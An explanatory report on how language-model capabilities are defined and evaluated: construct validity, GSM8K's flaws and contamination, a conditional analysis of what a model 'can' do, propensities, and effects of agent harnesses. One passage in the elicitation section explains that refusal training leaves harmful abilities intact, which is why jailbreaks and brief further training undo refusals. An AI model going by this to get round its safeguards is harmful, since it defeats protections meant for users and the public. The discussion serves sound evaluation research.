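# Defining capabilities and success criteria for evaluating language models

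## What links a test score to a claim about ability

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers, researchers and regulators evaluate these models mostly by giving them tasks and scoring the results. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or problems (its items) with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores influence investment and engineering effort. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that the European Union's AI Act also relies on benchmarks in several key provisions.

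A test score is a count of the questions a model answered as expected, say 950 out of 1,000. People want to use that count to claim that the model has a capability, such as reasoning or fixing software bugs. A capability is what a system can do reliably under stated conditions, not just what it did on one occasion. Nobody can measure it directly, the way one measures a person's height. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models. Inferring the construct from the count takes several choices, and any of them can go wrong.

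### From construct to claim in GSM8K

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe these choices as a chain. An evaluator starts from a construct (which they call a "phenomenon"), picks a task to represent it, scores the answers with a metric, and makes a claim about the construct based on the score. The tasks and scoring chosen to represent a construct are its operationalisation.

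Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from OpenAI. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built it for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) because the models of the time did badly at multi-step mathematical reasoning. They had people write about 8,500 word problems and kept about 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, and the solver has to work out how many each person eats, which is six.

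The construct here is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is answering school word problems. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as right if its final number equals the one in the answer key, regardless of the working. The claim comes last, when someone sees a score of 95% and concludes that the model reasons well.

### Where the chain can break

A test score can be hard to interpret when the construct, the ability the test is meant to measure, involves more than one skill. Cobbe and colleagues offered their math problems as a probe of "informal reasoning ability", and said the difficulty lay both in interpreting the question properly and in reasoning through the steps. A model may therefore reason soundly but still get a wrong answer because it misread the question or made a multiplication error. Cobbe and colleagues recognized the risk of arithmetic errors and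 gave their own models a calculator. Bean and colleagues propose going further by rating how much of each skill every problem demands, and by letting a model answer with an expression that the scoring software evaluates, so that arithmetic help does not vary between tests.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, attribute this kind of confusion to a missing definition. They distinguish the loose background concept, an explicit definition of it (the "systematized concept"), the measuring instrument, and the individual measurements. They think machine-learning researchers tend to skip the definition and go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. The definition is also the hardest part to supply for a word like "reasoning", whose boundaries people dispute.

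A task can also leave out part of the construct. GSM8K problems are meant to have answers, so the test doesn't measure whether a model notices when a question has none. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded 100 grade-school problems of this type into 4,473 variants, some of them unanswerable, and ran four models on them, the stronger two being o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models reliably declined when a question omitted essential information or cited fabricated evidence, but all four tended to compute a number when the question rested on an impossible premise. These models are well behind the current ones, so the result is better evidence about GSM8K's coverage than about what models do now.

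Some test items are also faulty. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of their problems contained serious errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, reviewed a sample of 300 of these problems, discarded 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. One discarded problem mentions ten stalls of cows at the start and twenty at the end. Their text gives an error rate of 5%, but their counts come to 9%. At that rate, a two-point gap between leading models may mean very little. Bad questions do not explain all the remaining errors, although people had begun to assume they did. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks in the same way, and on most of them no model they tested in January 2025 answered every question correctly.

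The metric can also introduce errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) examined GSM8K results from HELM, a public leaderboard whose software took the last number in a response as the answer. On one question, the software marked "$7" right and "$7.00" wrong, although the question gave prices in dollars and cents. About 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid as HELM scored them, and grading was at fault in more than 90% of those cases. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards, although the model had not changed. Exact match can also be too lenient. Cobbe and colleagues used the same rule to label solutions for training and acknowledged that some reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

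Even when the items are sound and the grader works, a score can fail to support a claim about ability, because the model may have been trained on the questions. The maths benchmark GSM8K has been on the internet since 2021, and developers train models on text from the internet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by having people write 1,205 new problems in the same style. The new problems closely resembled the old ones. Annotators who saw one new problem among four old ones picked it out 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance. Some models lost up to 8% on the new set, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more. The leading models of 2024 lost little or nothing, and Phi-2, a small model with a 6% drop, still solved over half of the new problems. Memorisation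 had inflated some scores, but it didn't account for all of the models' ability.

More recent evidence points the same way. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) rewrote GSM8K problems so that the story changed but the answer and the intended calculation did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.0 percentage points across 14 model configurations, and by 2.6 for GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Plain paraphrase barely lowered GPT-5's accuracy, and GSM-Symbolic, an older set of variants with different names and numbers, lowered it by 1.3 points. The 4.0-point drop is hard to interpret because Singh and colleagues filtered their variants towards difficulty. If three reference models all solved a variant, they kept it only when its similarity to the original fell within a set band. Some rewrites also add work. A shopper who has $11 left in one version has 1% of her money left in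 another, so the solver must also calculate the 1%. A drop on such items reflects both lost familiarity and extra difficulty, so the share of memorised answers cannot be calculated from it.

The losses look small among stronger models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorts the text of mathematics problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) lost far more. These results support the claim that the best models can do school mathematics.

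Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school problems, but ask for more argument when readers extend the result to logical reasoning. The scores are also weak evidence that one leading model reasons better than another, because scores near the ceiling no longer distinguish the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls this saturation and finds it in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examines.

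### Construct validity and its kinds

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the construct, the ability the test is meant to measure. It depends on the claim as well as the score, so a GSM8K score can be strong evidence that a model can solve school word problems but much weaker evidence that it can reason.

The idea of construct validity comes from psychological testing in the 1950s. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what investigators should examine before anyone publishes a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) then gave the concept its classic statement. Psychologists needed it for traits such as personality, which no one can observe directly. The theories that grew out of the paper matter most later, when an evaluator has scores to test.

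Evidence for construct validity comes in several kinds, and evaluators of language models have taken over the psychologists' names for them:

- Face validity is the plain impression, on inspection, that a test suits its construct.
- Content validity is coverage: the items represent all the important aspects of the construct, which GSM8K's do not if reasoning includes spotting an impossible question.
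- Ecological validity is the resemblance between the test and the real settings in which people would rely on the ability.
- Predictive validity is success in forecasting later performance, which for AI, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), means performance in real deployment.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same construct, so that models which do well on one mathematics benchmark also do well on others.
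- Discriminant validity is the absence of such agreement with tests of unrelated things; if mathematics scores rose and fell in step with scores on a spelling test, they might reflect something broader than mathematics.

An evaluator can rarely collect all of these. Psychologists also use criterion validity, which is a test's agreement with a standard that others have already validated. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) omits it because no such standard exists for the constructs it covers.

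### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues ran a systematic review to find out how often benchmark papers address any of this. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, then narrowed them to 2,189 with a keyword search and to 522 with GPT-4o mini. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each paper's construct, task, metric and claims.

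Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined the construct they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that many rival definitions exist for the same term. (The counts in the review's appendix, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, would make it slightly more than half.) Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in ordinary language. The makers of at least 27.0% of the benchmarks chose some material because it was easy to get. Exact match was by far the most common metric, and 81.3% used it at least in part. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of the other papers cannot tell whether a difference between models was due to chance.

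The reviewers answered yes 435 times and no 18 times when asked whether a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition. Going by those answers, benchmark makers seldom claim more than their definitions allow, despite the usual complaint about hype. The weaknesses come earlier, in what the terms mean and how well the tasks represent them.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers and reached only moderate agreement (.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), which is unsurprising given that the questions included whether a definition is "contested". The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it misses the past two years and the benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers the later period, but it surveys 52 studies of recommended practice rather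 than the benchmarks themselves. It also identifies construct validity as a key challenge, but leaves out the testing of AI agents, where methods are newest.

Carro and colleagues map the parts of a capability evaluation but don't put them in order. The order matters to someone designing an evaluation because each choice depends on the earlier ones. The evaluator first decides what to claim, about which system and under which conditions. The evaluator then decides what the named ability includes and whether evidence that would suffice for a person suffices for a model. The next steps are to choose tasks that require the ability, define success on each task, and set the score the claim needs. Finally, the evaluator decides how to check that the scores track the ability and not something else, and whether the criterion still applies once circumstances change.

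## Stating which system can do what, and under which conditions

To check the claim "this model can add two-digit numbers", an evaluator also needs to know which sums it covers, what counts as a right answer, how the question reaches the model, and which software counts as the model. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin supply these details and then propose a definition of "can". They borrow from a long debate about what it means for a person to be able to do something, but they do not assume that a language model is an agent. People already say that an enzyme cannot digest a certain protein, or that warm air can hold more moisture, without thinking of enzymes or air as agents.

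### The parts of an ability claim

The paper's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To test him, someone hands him vases. Each vase is a query, which is an occasion to exercise the ability, and each query has a success condition. Here, the condition is that Kevin's verdict matches what the tester already knows. For the ability to add two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and the success condition is the output 57.

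A query, here a pair of numbers, must be turned into text before a model can take it as input. The text could be "What is 23 + 34?" or "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", and a model may do well with one wording and badly with another. The wording is therefore one of the background conditions, which include anything that could affect the result without being part of the ability. In Kevin's case, they include the lighting and whether he may pick up the vase.

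Harding and Sharadin reject defining a capability as success on a benchmark. Most capabilities have no benchmark, and some, such as organising one particular person's calendar, will probably never have one.

### Where the model ends

People have to choose where a language model ends and the software around it begins. The model's core is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software cuts the user's text into tokens, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, often with some randomness. A commercial product usually adds hidden instructions, input and output filters, and programs that search the web or run code.

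Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function alone and treat everything else, even the software that splits text into tokens, as background conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention, and say that whatever stays the same across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. When a scaffold, or harness (the prompts, tools and software around the model), becomes very complex, they would treat the model and scaffold together as a new model. A claim about a coding agent is then a claim about a model together with its scaffold.

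Sometimes a system's parts can't be tested separately. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. How well the model sticks to the documents depends on which ones the retrieval software finds, so the testers keep the retrieval fixed and change only the model. Their results compare how the models perform with that retrieval software.

A claim can also have a user as its subject. "Inexperienced programmers can create malware using M" may be true even if M cannot create malware on its own, and the two claims need different tests.

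### The conditional analysis

A simple definition is that a model M can do X if it reliably succeeds at X under some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning researchers use something like this definition, and it gets two things right.

Capability requires reliability. A hypothetical program, UNIFORM, ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce any answer that a real language model produces, yet it can do almost nothing. *Ability and Possibility*, a paper on ability in general, similarly criticizes theories that equate ability with possibility, because they take even an accidental success as proof of ability.

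The simple definition also requires success only under some conditions. Kevin keeps his ability to spot forgeries even when the light is too bad for him to use it. Psychologists call this the difference between competence and performance.

But reliable success can still be a coincidence. Kevin may have memorised these vases, or he may be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, someone can prompt a model to output 57 whatever the question, then ask for 23 + 34, and the model will answer correctly without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin give the real example of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples where those rules gave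 the wrong answer.

Their own definition adds a condition to exclude such cases. M can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across the queries for X: if the aim of doing X best explains M's output, the output succeeds at X. More loosely, M can do X if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

"Trying" here requires no will or desire. Harding and Sharadin propose a test with two parts:

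- If the evaluator changes the query in a way that matters to X, such as replacing 23 with 24, the output should change.
- If the evaluator changes only something that does not matter to X, such as writing "plus" for "+", the output should stay the same.

The prompt that requires the output 57 fails the first part. A prompt for a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, because rewording alone can change the number. An output that passes both parts can still be wrong, in which case it counts as a failed attempt.

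To apply the definition, an evaluator generates many queries and runs them under several sets of background conditions. The evaluator then uses a test chosen in advance to discard outputs that were not attempts, and calculates the success rate among the rest. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions.

### What elicitation changes

Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do. On this account, putting a few solved examples in the prompt mainly gets the model to attempt the intended task, while prompting it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

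The same distinction applies when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly makes the model attempt them less often and leaves the ability in place. That would explain why some prompts ("jailbreaks") get round the refusals and why a little further training undoes them. Similarly, a product with a perfect output filter can no longer produce harmful output, but the model inside it still can.

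Harding and Sharadin's account also changes how to compare two models. Giving both the same prompt can be unfair, because it may suit one of them better. They would instead look for the conditions in which each model does best, excluding any in which the prompt gives the answer away.

The definition does not settle whether heavy elicitation reveals an ability or creates one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can add, and that multiplies correctly once a prompt exhaustively explains how to multiply by repeated addition. The outputs would pass the test for trying, so under the conditional analysis the model can multiply in those conditions. That is too generous for someone who wants to know what the model itself contributes. The practical remedy is to include the explanation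 in the claim, as in "M can multiply when the prompt teaches the method".

### Objections to the conditional analysis

The best-known objection to this definition long predates language models. Suppose a developer trained a model so well that no prompt could ever get it to attempt hate speech. It seems natural to say that the model has lost the ability to produce it. But "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true, in which case the definition wrongly implies that the model still has the ability.

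Harding and Sharadin reply that they could adopt an amendment from Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*. On that theory, John can swim across the river if some action is practically available to him such that, if he tries to do it, he swims across. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it. The perfectly trained model has no such action available, so it lacks the ability. But the conditional analysis was appealing because it kept ability separate from tendency, and the amendment makes a model's abilities depend on what it tends to do.

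Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, doubt that conditional theories of ability can be repaired. They argue that these theories take for granted that the agent can perform basic actions, and so cannot explain what ability is. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that treating ability as a disposition to succeed when trying inherits some of the same problems. Much of this is not a problem for an evaluator, who needs a theory only to sort true ability claims from false ones. Kearl and Wallace accept that a theory with only that aim may take some abilities for granted.

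The test for trying is also difficult to apply in practice. Harding and Sharadin concede that for some abilities, such as translation, any change to the input matters, so there are no irrelevant changes to use in the second part of the test. The test also suits short answers better than essays or code, because a harmless rewording of the prompt will usually change the text of an essay or program.

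Discarding outputs is the most worrying step because it can hide failures. Suppose a model adds small numbers correctly but guesses at large ones. Its guesses vary with the wording of the question, so the test classifies them as non-attempts. The evaluator discards them, and the model gets a near-perfect score on addition. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims based on a narrow range of attempted queries, but the danger is serious enough that evaluators should always publish the share of outputs they discarded and the queries those outputs came from.

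### Rival accounts, and what a failure shows

On the conditional analysis, a failed item proves little by itself, because the output may not have been an attempt, or other conditions might have suited the model better. Success under one good set-up is enough to show that a model can do X, but showing that it cannot requires failed attempts under every reasonable set-up. Anwar and colleagues likewise warn that prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) can reveal a capability but cannot rigorously establish that one is absent.

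Another way to define a capability is as a match between two functions over a stated domain. If *f* is the model, *g* is the function that performs the task correctly and *A* is a set of inputs, the claim is that *f* approximates *g* on *A*. For example, the claim might be that the model adds correctly for all whole numbers below 10,000. Only failures inside the domain count against the claim. This definition makes claims clear, but it handles refusals badly. A model that declines to answer does not match *g*, so by this definition it lacks the capability, even if adding one sentence to the prompt would make it comply.

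Another account defines a capability as a computation inside the model. On this account, a model can add if part of its network computes sums, even if that part is inactive when someone asks a question. A wrong answer is then almost no evidence that the capability is missing. This definition is attractive for dangerous capabilities, because later training might bring a dormant computation into use. But the computation is hard to find, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that technical problems limit the approach in practice. They also describe a statistical version, borrowed from psychology, in which capabilities are the hidden factors that best explain why some models do better than others. Those factors may not correspond to anything people would recognise as an ability.

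In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) define capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over similar conditions. Their definition is meant for engineers who have to repair a model. They group test items by the information supplied, the type of task, the operations required and the form of the answer. They treat one failed item as only an observation, and repeated failure across a group of similar items as a sign of a weakness.

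Li and colleagues' own case shows why the grouping helps. After further training, a model's score on BBH, a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, because a fault in the training had stopped it from learning when to end a response. This made it look worse at reasoning. When they corrected the fault and left the training data unchanged, the score rose to 66.44, which was higher than before the further training.

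When a task has several steps, an evaluator can also intervene on the earlier ones. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, defines capability as the probability of success on a step given what the evaluator does to the steps before it:

Cap(*X*; *a*) = P(*X* = 1 | do(*A* = *a*))

Here *X* = 1 means success on the step, and *a* indicates whether the evaluator leaves the earlier steps alone, supplies their correct results or supplies false ones. Suppose a model has to read figures off a chart and add them, and it gets half of the totals right. If its accuracy rises to 95% when the evaluator supplies the correct figures, most of the errors came from reading the chart.

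### Capability and propensity

A propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A model that can tell which of two boxes holds more money may still choose the one with less because it favours red boxes over blue ones. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for measuring capabilities and propensities together.

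They start from a standard model in educational testing, which gives the probability of success on an item as

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. More ability always helps.

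With a propensity, more can hurt. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious chooser takes the first and a reckless one takes the last. Success therefore requires a level of risk aversion within a band, and the formula needs a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ:

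P(success) = *A* σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, and *A* scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. The full version also makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success near one half at each limit. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the last term becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ability, so capability is the special case in which a system cannot have too much of the trait.

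Romero-Alvarado and colleagues induced extreme levels, high or low, of four propensities in models from six families. The propensities included risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Propensity estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone. The conditions favoured the method, because the researchers induced the tendencies themselves and measured them with easy questions so that lack of ability would not interfere. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method detects deliberate shifts, but weaker evidence that it can measure the milder tendencies of a model that has not been shifted.

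### Failures of the model and failures of its harness

For agents, which act through tools over many steps, the harness can matter as much as the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four models in each of four general-purpose harnesses, with the same tasks, permissions and resource limits. One of their benchmarks, SWE-bench-45, has 45 real software problems that would each take an experienced developer at least an hour. The table gives the percentage solved, averaged over four runs.

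| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

MiniMax solves almost twice as many problems as DeepSeek in the OpenCode harness, but DeepSeek is ahead in Codex CLI. Someone who had tested only one harness would have reported a clear ranking of the two models without seeing that the other harness reverses it. Under Harding and Sharadin's rule of comparing each model at its best, MiniMax leads by 62.8 to 36.1.

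On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over very long inputs, MiniMax scored 87.0 with Codex CLI and no more than 24.0 with any other harness tested, so Codex CLI is not a poor harness for MiniMax on every task.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish solving a task from completing a run validly. A run is a valid completion if it ends normally and leaves a result that the grader can read, whether right or wrong. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several simulated days, Kimi completed 100% of its runs validly with Codex CLI but scored only 11.96 out of 100. With DeepAgents, it completed only 53.25% validly but scored 58.65. Low scores on valid runs are a reason to examine the model's planning and actions, while runs that break off early are a reason to examine time limits, the tool interface and how the harness recovers from errors.

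Even a close audit may not explain why a model scores worse with some harnesses than with others. An audit of Kimi's ClawMark runs searched for cases where its reasoning included a stated intention to act but its response contained neither an action nor any visible text. This happened in 40.5% of runs with Pi CLI, in 6.75% with Codex CLI, and never with the other two harnesses, which were the two that scored well. Within a single harness, however, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the rest, so something else must account for most of the gap. The experiment swaps whole harnesses, so it cannot identify which component is responsible, and often the fairest description is that this model and this harness work badly together.

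### One model, three scores

Suppose an evaluator gives a model, M, 100 software bugs to fix. A fix succeeds if the program then passes a set of tests that M has not seen. The evaluator uses three set-ups:

- In the plain set-up, M receives the bug report and the relevant files in one prompt, has no tools and returns one fix. It scores 62.
- In the workshop set-up, a harness lets M search the code, run the program and revise its fix for up to an hour. It scores 91.
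- In the product set-up, M runs inside a company's coding assistant, which stops every run after five minutes. It scores 40.

With 100 bugs, chance alone could move each score by up to about ten points either way, so the differences are real.

The score of 62 supports the claim that M fixes about 62% of bugs like these in one attempt, without tools, when given the bug report and the relevant files. The score is useful for comparing M with another model under the same restrictions, but M might fix more bugs with tools or more attempts.

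The score of 91 supports the claim that M with the workshop harness fixes about 91% of bugs like these. If 91% is reliable enough for the purpose, the score is also the best evidence for the general claim that M can fix such bugs. Before making the general claim, the evaluator should check that the harness does not supply the fixes, that M gives a different fix for a different bug in the same file, and that M still succeeds when someone renames the variables.

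The score of 40 supports the claim that the company's assistant, with its five-minute limit, fixes about 40% of bugs like these, which is what a customer needs to know. It does not show that M cannot fix the other 60. M missed only nine bugs in the workshop set-up, so it must have fixed at least 51 of those 60 there.

The records of the product runs may show what went wrong. Suppose 50 runs hit the time limit and M fixed the bug in 40 of the remaining 50. The success rate among finished runs is 80%, but the evaluator cannot promise 80% if the company removes the limit, because the runs that finished in time probably involved the easier bugs. If M had stopped in most runs to ask for permission to edit a file, the low score would reflect a propensity, and changing the instruction might be enough to raise it.

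The nine bugs that M did not fix in the workshop are the best candidates for bugs it cannot fix. Three set-ups are too few to establish that, so the evaluator can say only that M did not fix them when given an hour and those tools.

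## Defining abilities that have no single defining feature

People can agree on how many bugs a model fixed because each fix either passes the hidden tests or fails them. There is no comparable test for whether a model can reason. Before choosing tasks, the evaluator has to decide what reasoning includes, and even people who use the word confidently find it very hard to define.

A traditional definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions, which are features that every case has and that nothing else has in combination. For example, a triangle is a closed flat figure with three straight sides. Reasoning is harder to define this way. Suppose it is defined as drawing conclusions that follow from premises by explicit steps. This excludes a doctor who works out the most likely illness from a patient's symptoms, which is reasoning even though the symptoms do not guarantee the diagnosis. It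 also includes a pocket calculator, which follows explicit steps to results that do follow, though few people would say that it reasons. Widening the definition to "using information to reach a conclusion" would include the doctor, but it would also include smoke alarms.

"Understanding" is no easier to define. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the answers right on a test. EQUATION calculates the distance as ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets only 76% right. A scientist who thinks understanding is a matter of performance will rank LOOK-UP higher. Another, who thinks it depends on a system's internal workings, will prefer EQUATION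 because it contains the relation between time and distance. The two scientists disagree even though they accept the same facts. Other people add requirements about how the system acquired its ability or whether it has conscious experience.

In 1950, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann listed intelligence, along with time, truth and number, among the interesting concepts that simple definitions fail to capture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes the passage at length.

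### A survey of researchers in 2023

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 46 practitioners scored eight standard language tasks from 1 to 6 for how clearly and consistently their field defined them. No task got a 6 from everyone. Machine translation and coreference resolution (working out which expressions refer to the same thing) scored fairly well. Sentiment analysis (judging the feeling that a text expresses) and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) were the least clear, each with scores ranging from 2 to 6. Of the eight tasks, inference is the closest to what people now call reasoning.

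The survey had only 46 respondents, 32 of them academic researchers. Respondents rated how clear the definitions seemed, but the survey didn't collect the definitions themselves, so two people who both answered 6 may have had different ones in mind. The survey predates current models and is now mainly of historical interest.

Subramonian and colleagues usefully separate disagreement about what a task is from disagreement about how to measure it. A disagreement of the first kind led to MNLI, a test of inference. An older test took all its sentences from one genre of text, and MNLI's creators thought the ability had to extend to many genres. Disagreement of the second kind can arise in translation, where researchers who agree that a good translation is one that people judge to be good may still argue about which scoring formula best predicts those judgements. A better formula can settle that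 argument, but not an argument about what inference is.

A benchmark can also change the concept it was meant to measure. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD, a popular set of questions about short passages, led many researchers to think of "question answering", which they had previously thought of as searching for information, as reading comprehension.

### Games and the boundary nobody drew

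People use words like "reasoning" without a definition, and the best-known explanation of how comes from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asks the reader to check whether board games, card games, ball games and children's games all have something in common. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it has no opponent. Skill and luck matter in some games, and the skill in chess is unlike the skill in tennis. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has little else in common with the rest.

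Wittgenstein finds a network of overlapping and criss-crossing similarities. He calls them family resemblances, because relatives may resemble one another in build, eye colour or walk without all sharing any one of these traits. He also compares such a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, although none runs its whole length.

Wittgenstein calls it playing with words to say that games have something in common because each has at least one feature from the list. He does not claim that every concept lacks a common feature, as Al Zoubi (2016) points out in *Wittgenstein and Family Concepts*. All triangles, for example, have three sides. The examples show only that a word can be meaningful without a common feature, so failure to find one for "reasoning" does not prove that the word is meaningless.

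Wittgenstein says of the boundary of the concept "game", "You can draw one; for none has so far been drawn." People draw boundaries for particular purposes. Defining a pace as 75 centimetres helps with surveying a field, but "ten paces" was a usable measure before that. Telling someone to stand "roughly there" works too. In another example, someone asks him to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. That person can fairly object that this was not the sort of game they meant, even if they had not thought of dice when they asked.

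An evaluator may define "reasoning" in a certain test as solving word problems of two to eight steps, but it would be a mistake to claim that everyone had meant this all along. Wittgenstein says that a sharpened concept is akin to the original but not the same, like a drawing with clear outlines beside one with blurred patches of colour. The more blurred the original, the greater the number of sharp drawings that fit it equally well. Where the colours merge completely, a circle would fit as well as a heart, and he thinks anyone who looks for definitions in ethics or aesthetics is in that position. "Reasoning" seems less blurred than that. A definition that left out mathematical proof would be wrong, but several reasonable definitions would remain.

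### Whether resemblance is too loose

Critics object that everything resembles everything else in some way, so resemblance alone would let anything count as a game. Al Zoubi shows that counting only relevant resemblances does not fully answer this objection. Winning and losing are surely relevant to games, yet wars and competitions for jobs also have winners and losers.

Counting shared features partly answers the objection. Al Zoubi reproduces a diagram by the philosopher Renford Bambrough, in which five objects have the features ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE and BCDE. No feature belongs to all five objects, but any two of them share three. In general, if a thing must have at least *k* features from a list of *n*, any two members share at least 2*k* − *n*, which here is 8 − 5 = 3. The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis described a looser pattern, AB, BC, CD, DE, in which the first and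 last items share no features. Fortis discusses this pattern in *Family resemblance and semantics*. The objection is a good one against such chains but much weaker against a fixed list with a high threshold.

Rosch and Mervis also argued that members of a category should resemble one another more than they resemble members of contrasting categories, and that a feature is a useful cue if it is common inside the category and rare outside it. By that standard, winning and losing are poor evidence that something is a game, because many other kinds of contest have them too. Rosch and Mervis could not run the experiment with ordinary categories, so they demonstrated the pattern with artificial categories of meaningless items, which Fortis notes as a weakness in the evidence.

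People usually choose the list of features to suit their purposes. Bambrough imagines islanders who group trees by whether they are good for building boats or houses. They see one kind of tree in a plantation that a botanist would call mixed, and several kinds in one that the botanist would call uniform. Both groupings are based on real features of the trees, such as height and thickness. An evaluator can likewise decide which features matter by asking what someone will do with the result.

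### Unforeseen cases, lasting disputes and common causes

Three other ideas about concepts are easy to confuse with family resemblance, and each calls for something different from the evaluator.

A concept has what Waismann calls open texture if neither its established use nor any fact about the world decides whether it applies to some possible new case. He imagines an animal next door that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The established use of "cat" does not settle whether this animal is one. Even "gold" has open texture, because a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and also emit a new kind of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts point out that people can make an ordinary vague word like "tall" precise by agreeing on a height, such as 1.835 metres for a man. People cannot remove open texture in advance this way, because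 they do not know which new cases will turn up.

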